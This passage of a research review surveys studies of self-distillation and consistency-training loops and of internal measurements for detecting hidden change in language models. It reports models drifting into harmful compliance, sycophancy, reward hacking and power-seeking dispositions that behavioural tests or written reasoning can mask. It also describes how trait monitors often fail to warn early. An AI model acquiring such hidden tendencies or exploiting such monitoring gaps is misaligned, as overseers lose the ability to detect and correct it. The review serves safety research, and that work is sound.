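In all of these loops except DPO, the model imitates the previous generation. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* shows that giving the teacher one extra word can change the results a lot. Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang began with 20 harmful requests that the models refused or answered safely. The teacher received each request with a cue, such as "Excellent", and the student learned to give the same answer without the cue. Teacher and student were the same network,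 so every update to the student also changed the teacher.

After six passes through the 20 requests, Qwen3 14B complied with 97 percent of the harmful requests in a separate test, up from 31 percent. Phi-4 14B, a Microsoft model, went from 26 to 94 percent after four passes. Their scores on grade-school mathematics and on following instructions did not decline. These figures are peaks, because the researchers picked the point in training where harmful compliance was highest on a smaller set of questions, excluding models that often wrote nonsense. With enough further training, the answers became unusable.

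Without a cue, every model would already match its teacher, so every model would be a fixed point of this loop. With a cue, a model can be a fixed point only when the cue no longer affects its answers. Training on the teacher's answers brings the student closer to the teacher, but it also changes the teacher, which can create a new gap between them.

Suppose that an answer begins with "Here" 1 percent of the time, and that the cue always adds 0.1 to the log-odds of that word. If the student fully matches the teacher in each round, the teacher's log-odds then rise by another 0.1. After 46 rounds, half of the answers begin with "Here". If the teacher had stayed fixed, the student would have stopped at 1.1 percent.

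Two controls support this account. Harmful compliance did not increase when the researchers froze the teacher, or when they trained the model on the original safe answers. The increase came from updating the teacher along with the student.

The calculation explains why the loop keeps moving, but not why it moves toward compliance. When the researchers added "Excellent" to the original model's prompts without training it, compliance stayed about the same or fell. They suggest that the cue slightly changes the first few words of the answer, where a refusal usually begins, and that repeated training magnifies the change. Most of the shift in the outputs was in the first few tokens, which fits this explanation. The cue "Do not help with my request" favored refusal and did not cause the problem. The researchers regard their explanation as preliminary.

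The researchers also found a way to select harmless prompts that had this effect, although randomly chosen ones did not. Training on answers to the selected prompts raised Qwen3 14B's compliance to 83 percent. The increase was greater in larger models, up to the largest tested, which had 32 billion weights.

A developer who tested only mathematics and instruction-following would have seen no change in the model, even though its answers to harmful requests changed almost completely. Those tests covered only part of the model's outputs, so the mismatch can be explained without a hidden change of motive. The study compared the models' outputs but not their internals, so it doesn't show whether their motivations changed or they only lost the habit of opening with a refusal.

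### Training a model to agree with itself

Many developers train models on their own answers after selecting or revising those answers for consistency. Africa and Mani of the UK AI Security Institute tested seven such methods on 108 models that they had deliberately given some fault (*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, 2026). One method samples three answers and keeps the one the model rates most likely. Another asks the model to improve its draft and trains it on the revision. Each experiment ran for a single round, so it shows how a model might start to change under repeated training, but not where it would settle.

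Whether a fault grew or shrank depended on the fault. Reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, decreased in 63 percent of runs. A broad tendency to give harmful answers, which the models had acquired from narrow training on bad advice, decreased in 72 percent. Sycophancy decreased in only 25 percent and usually got worse. Reliance on misleading patterns in restaurant reviews increased about as often as it decreased.

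In a comparison closer to plain self-training, the researchers trained models on their single most likely answer to each prompt, without selecting or revising answers. On average, sycophancy fell by only 0.7 percentage points, while reward hacking fell by 7.1. The same procedure can therefore leave one fault nearly unchanged while reducing another.

Africa and Mani suggest that sycophancy survives because it is a coherent habit, whereas reward hacking takes many forms that training can easily disrupt. As evidence, they report that two models of different sizes gave much more similar answers on the sycophancy prompts than on the reward-hacking ones. This evidence is indirect, since two models can agree on an answer that would be easy to train away. Africa and Mani did not test models that behave well only for strategic reasons, but they expect such scheming to be coherent too.

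Stability in one fault was also weak evidence about other faults. On a separate test of harmful requests, the models almost never complied before consistency training. Afterward, their average score on a scale from 0 to 1 rose from 0.003 to 0.113, with an increase in 489 of 494 runs. The original fault must have become less common in many of these runs.

One of the seven methods trains a model to have the same internal activity whether or not the prompt contains a cue that tends to bring out the fault. This reduced reward hacking by an average of 55 percentage points but increased sycophancy by 19. The sycophantic models already flattered users without the cue, so the training taught them to match a sycophantic pattern. Making internal activity more stable can therefore preserve bad tendencies as well as good ones.

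### The case that remains untested

The table lists the loops that ran for more than one round, with the weights from which each generation started.

| Loop | Starting weights | Did the tested behavior settle? | Internal measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bertrand and colleagues, with real data | Previous generation | Overall image quality did in some mixtures | None |
| Roe and colleagues, main loops | Original model | Trait scores often did | None |
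| Roe and colleagues, continued document training | Previous generation | No significant growth in traits | None |
| *Break Step*, StableLM | Both kinds | Variety and perplexity leveled off | None reported |
| Gupte and colleagues | Previous generation | No, predictions got worse | Feature dictionaries |
| Vo and colleagues | Original model | No, the preference faded | Trace of the preference |
| *Progressive Misalignment* | Previous generation | Only on unrelated tasks | None |

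None of these studies measured a model's internals in an accumulating loop after its behavior had settled, and no other published experiment appears to have done so. Hidden changes could build up unnoticed under those conditions. The two studies that measured internals did so while the models' behavior was still changing, not in the loops where behavior settled.

Researchers could start by adding feature dictionaries to the StableLM loop or to the continued document training. They would need several runs and a way to distinguish a rotation of the representations from a change in what the representations do. They would also need many more than 12 test questions, because otherwise they could mistake a change that affects only rare answers for one that affects no outputs.

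Even that experiment might reveal little about motivations. The model openly displayed every trait in these loops, such as bliss or a fondness for owls, at the start. A hidden motive would be more like the knowledge of Korean that Lee and colleagues trained a model to conceal. Researchers could suppress a trait in this way, run an accumulating loop on unrelated text until the outputs settled, and test at intervals how quickly a little training brought the trait back. If the speed of recovery changed while the outputs did not, something relevant to the trait would have changed inside the model.

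## Whether hidden change can be detected inside a model

How quickly a model relearns something can reveal a hidden tendency, but measuring that speed requires training the model again. Researchers can also examine the model's internal activity directly. Several 2026 studies of ordinary fine-tuning found internal changes that standard behavioral tests missed.

### How trait readings work

A trait reading measures how far a model's internal activity has moved in a direction associated with a trait. Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) used such directions, which they called persona vectors, to track changes in a model's character during fine-tuning. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) built a monitor based on the same idea in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*.

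They first found a direction for each trait in the original model. For harmlessness, they wrote five instructions to be safe and responsible and five to ignore safety, and combined each with 30 questions. They recorded the activity at one layer just before the model answered. If h⁺ is the average activity under the safe instructions and h⁻ the average under the others, the direction is

d = (h⁺ − h⁻) / |h⁺ − h⁻|

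Dividing by the length of the difference gives d a length of 1. At intervals during fine-tuning, they then ran 115 neutral prompts through the model and averaged the activity. The reading compares this average, h, with the average before fine-tuning, h₀:

reading = h·d − h₀·d

Suppose a layer has only two units and d is (0.6, 0.8). If the average activity moves from (1, 1) to (2, 3), the reading is 3.6 − 1.4 = 2.2. If it moves at right angles to d, for example by (0.8, −0.6), the reading is zero.

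Nghiem and colleagues took readings for seven traits, including honesty, power-seeking and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). They fitted a formula that uses these readings to predict how often a model gives misaligned answers. On three kinds of training data not used in the fitting, the formula missed 1.8 percent of the dangerous versions of the models and wrongly flagged 2.0 percent of the safe ones. A single persona vector for "evil" missed 3.7 percent and wrongly flagged 25.5 percent.

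The monitor rarely gave early warning. In 24 harmful training runs, it raised the alarm before the model's answers became measurably misaligned in four runs, at the same time in 16, and afterward in four. It also failed on models that were already misaligned when training began.

These figures show that trait readings can predict misalignment visible in a model's answers, because the researchers used the answers to decide which versions were dangerous. If a change never showed in the answers, they would have nothing to fit the formula to.

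### A shift that reasoning hid

In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) found a case where the instrument's readings changed but the results of a standard behavioral test did not. The study used two open models: Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason in writing before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has no separate reasoning phase. Kaplan fine-tuned copies of each on 6,000 medical questions, replacing a growing share of the correct answers with subtly harmful ones.

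The main test used 30 non-medical questions, each in six wordings, about whether the model would take more resources, access or autonomy than its task required. Another language model judged the answers, and only clearly declining counted as aligned. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of aligned answers compared with the same model fine-tuned only on correct advice. It gives the power-seeking reading as a percentage of the shift in the fully harmful model.

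| Harmful share of training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Qwen, reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Qwen, internal power-seeking reading | 20% | 49% | 71% | 94% | 100% |
| Llama | – | – | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |

With reasoning on, Qwen answered like the model trained on correct advice until 90 percent of its training advice was harmful. With reasoning off, its shift toward self-interest was already 71 percent complete at 75 percent harmful advice, and so was the shift in its power-seeking reading. The model trained on 75 percent harmful advice gave harmful answers to 2 percent of new medical questions with reasoning on and 42 percent with reasoning off.

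At a harmful share of 75 percent, 256 tokens of reasoning reduced the visible shift from 21 points to 5. Meaningless filler of the same length seemed to hide about half as much, though this result is less certain. Misaligned reasoning came before an aligned answer in under 2 percent of replies, so the model did not appear to be reasoning its way to a bad answer and then covering it up.

Kaplan suggests that the training, which contained no written reasoning, mainly changed how the model answers without reasoning. Reasoning may also bring back the effects of the model's earlier safety training. A smaller part of the effect may come from the measurement scale, because with reasoning on, nearly all answers were aligned, which left little room for differences to show.

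This was ordinary fine-tuning on text that a researcher had chosen, not a self-training loop, and the hidden change showed once Kaplan altered a setting. That setting works by changing the prompt the model receives, so the model's output distribution had already changed, even though its measured behavior had not. Someone who thinks that motivations are dispositions can say that the model had acquired a new one and that the first test was run under the wrong conditions to reveal it. Kaplan also took the internal readings with reasoning off, where the behavior had changed too, so they are not evidence of internal change without any change in outputs.

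The main weakness of these readings is that they can show that a model has changed without showing that the change is harmful. Fine-tuning on correct advice also shifted Qwen's power-seeking reading, but did not make its answers more self-interested. The further shift caused by harmful answers was about half as large.

Nghiem and colleagues had the same problem when they trained models on either dangerous or harmless answers to the same questions about extreme sports. In one model, training on the harmless answers moved the readings 72 percent as far as training on the dangerous ones. The pattern across all seven traits still distinguished the two kinds of training fairly well, so several readings together may reveal a difference that a single reading misses.

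### Internal change while behavior looks flat

Trait readings can find only traits that someone has thought to look for. Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology*, used a method that does not require choosing a trait first. They ran 750 prompts through a model and treated its activity at the end of each prompt as a point in space. Persistent homology describes the shape of this cloud of points by growing a ball around each one. As the balls grow, nearby points join into clusters and rings of points form loops. The method records the ball sizes at which each cluster or loop appears and disappears.

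The researchers fine-tuned four models to be helpful, harmless or both. In three of them, the refusal rate on harmful prompts stayed at 2 to 3 percent, within the noise, while the shape of the cloud changed considerably. Most of the change came early in training. To check this, the researchers shuffled the order of the saved versions and found that early change was more concentrated in the real order than in the shuffled ones in 11 of 12 combinations of model and training goal. The fourth model, Phi-3, had already learned to follow instructions, and its refusal rate rose to between 8 and 40 percent.

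A flat refusal rate is weak evidence that behavior had settled, though, because it is only a coarse summary of the outputs. Malhotra and colleagues found that next-token probabilities changed even while the refusal rate stayed flat. The model's internals changed fastest at about the same time as these probabilities did, or slightly earlier.

For a self-training loop, the method would have one advantage over a feature dictionary, which can become outdated when representations change. Rotating the whole cloud of representations leaves the distances between its points unchanged, so a pure rotation would not register as a change of shape, though stretching would. However, a change of shape does not show which trait, if any, has changed.

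In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how long a representation survives after the behavior it supports has disappeared. They trained small language models on an artificial grammar in which each symbol can be written in several interchangeable ways, like synonyms. They then continued training on text that used only some of the synonyms (half of them in the main experiment).

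Before long, the models almost never wrote the deleted synonyms. But when a prompt contained one, the models could still use it to predict what came next, and their internal activity was almost the same as for the retained synonyms. This changed only after orders of magnitude more training.

Luo and colleagues traced the two changes to different causes. The training text steadily pushes the models away from the deleted synonyms, while random noise in the updates makes the representations decay. Under the Adam optimizer, each update moves a weight by roughly the learning rate η. After t steps, steady updates move the weight by about ηt, while random ones partly cancel and move it by about η√t. Moving a weight by 0.01 with η = 0.0001 would take about 100 steady steps or 10,000 random ones. With a learning rate ten times smaller, it would take about 1,000 steady steps or 1,000,000 random ones.

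The experiments fitted this account. Across three learning rates η, the time to suppress the behavior was proportional to 1/η, and the time to lose the representations was proportional to 1/η². The researchers also changed the training objective so that it stopped penalizing the deleted synonyms once they were unlikely enough, but the representations still decayed on the same schedule. Strong weight decay made them decay sooner, while a pull toward the original weights delayed or prevented the decay.

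Researchers trained a model on English and French, then on English alone. Well before the hundredth step of the English-only training, the model stopped writing French, but its representations of French deteriorated only after that step. Until then, it recovered French immediately when retrained on it, and afterward much less readily. In larger models for writing code, the researchers found a similar delay between the two changes only in limited cases.

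This study provides stronger evidence than the other two that a model's internals can keep changing after a behavior has settled. But the output distribution was not fixed, because the models' predictions got worse on text containing the deleted synonyms as the representations decayed. A tester who used only prompts like the training text would have missed this decline. The training data also came from a fixed source, not from the model's own output.

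The result also complicates the earlier calculation about the hidden Korean, in which only weight decay could weaken a detector that the training text never activated. In a real network, different inputs share many weights, so training on English can disrupt the model's French. A hidden ability could therefore fade in an accumulating loop even if the loop's text never used it.

### Whether internal evidence settles the matter

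A network's behavior fits many explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether looking inside the network leaves only one, using networks small enough to search thoroughly. Their main example has two hidden layers of three units each and computes XOR, a function that returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

They looked for explanations in two ways. First, they searched the network for circuits, or sub-networks, that computed XOR perfectly on their own, and found 85. They then interpreted the units in each circuit as logical steps such as AND and OR, and found an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per circuit, or more than 45,000 in all.

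Second, the researchers started from an algorithm and looked for units whose activity matched its steps. XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both", for example, or as "A without B, or B without A". Units counted as a match if the network responded as the algorithm predicted when the researchers replaced those units' activity. They tried two algorithms, and both matched perfectly. There were 159 ways to place them in the network.

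The median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five. Choosing only the simplest explanations still left more than one.

A defender of such explanations can reply that toy networks have too much spare capacity. Méloux and colleagues found fewer explanations when a network had to learn several tasks at once, and a large language model learns many. But the last few layers of a larger network that recognized handwritten digits still contained 3,209 valid circuits.

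Another reply is that an explanation only needs to let us predict and control the model, so having several explanations is harmless, much as several attributions of belief can predict a model's behavior equally well. This may satisfy a developer who wants to prevent some action, but it is less satisfying to a representationalist, who thinks there is a fact about which internal state causes the action.

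Many of the differences between circuits may also be superficial. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five language models for the task of continuing a repeated sequence. The circuits differed depending on how common the words in the prompts were, and even between repeated extractions on the same kind of prompt. But connections found with one kind of prompt also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits achieved at least 99 percent of their performance.

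To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small models to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue. The tests distinguished the two mechanisms. If researchers extracted a circuit from each generation of a self-training loop and the circuits looked different, they would need tests like these before concluding that the model had begun to work differently.

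The steering vector for a trait is not unique either. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, point out that adding a direction that has no effect on the later layers to a steering vector leaves the vector's effect on the outputs unchanged, at least for small steps. They used two different methods to compute steering vectors for sentiment in Llama 3.1 8B. The two vectors pointed more than 120 degrees apart, but steering with either one produced text with similar sentiment scores.

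Their evidence for real models is weaker than their argument. They added random vectors at right angles to the original steering vectors, which barely changed the trait scores. In the smaller of their two models, though, these additions changed the logits about as much as the steering did. The experiments show that vectors in different directions can produce nearly the same trait score, but not that they produce the same outputs.

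Their analysis also covers a case that matters more for loops, in which rotating a layer's activity leaves the outputs unchanged but can change a reading taken along the old direction. Suppose the activity for some trait lies along a direction d. If that activity is rotated 60 degrees away from d, a reading along d falls by half, so the trait seems to have weakened when only the coordinates have changed. Finding the direction again in each generation would correct for a rotation, but not for every kind of recoding.

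### What a sound test needs

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to respond. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has a similar problem, because many of its methods find plausible explanations even in networks with random weights. A claim to have found hidden change inside a model needs at least four safeguards:

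1. A null comparison shows what the method reports when there is nothing to find. Researchers can run the same analysis on networks with random weights, or compare two training runs that differ only in their random seed. Two such runs of Kaplan's fully harmful Qwen differed by about a fifth of the full shift on some traits, while a different choice of test prompts changed the readings by only 1 to 3 percent. Error bars based on the prompts alone would have been far too narrow.
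2. A matched benign control separates harmful change from the effects of training in general. For a self-training loop, this could be an identical loop that starts from a model without the suspected trait.
3. Varied inputs should include settings and topics that the training text does not cover. Kaplan found the hidden shift by switching off reasoning, and Luo and colleagues found the slow decay by testing French on a model that was training only on English.
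4. An intervention shows whether the internal state affects behavior. A reading shows only that the state accompanies a trait. To show that it is a cause, researchers have to change the state and see whether the behavior changes with it.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) shows why the intervention needs its own controls. Yavuz chose 12 units in a small Qwen model that was answering questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the correct answer by 27 percent, while doing the same to 12 random units had almost no effect. But replacing the chosen units' activity with their activity on other capital questions also made almost no difference. The units carried a nearly constant signal that the model needed for every question, with no information specific to any one question. Similarly, switching off a supposed power-seeking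 state might change a model's behavior by breaking something that every answer depends on.

In a second experiment, three small models had to identify something and then answer a question about it. The answer to one riddle is "Scar", the villain of *The Lion King*, and solving it involves first identifying the hero, Simba. Yavuz took the activity of 12 units from a run in which the model was asked only for the main character and copied it into a run on the riddle. The model then answered "Simba". Similar copying changed the preferred answer for 28 of 32 combinations of model and riddle, while copying random units never did. In 17 of the 28, two non-overlapping subsets of the 12 units were each enough to change the answer. Finding one state that can cause a behavior therefore does not rule out others, and removing one cause may not change the behavior if another takes over.

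At an exact output fixed point, varying the inputs would reveal no difference between generations, so detecting one would require intervening inside the model. In the network whose two motives cancel on every input, disabling one would let the other affect the output. A strict dispositionalist could answer that this, like surgery on the super-super-spartan, shows only how an altered system behaves.
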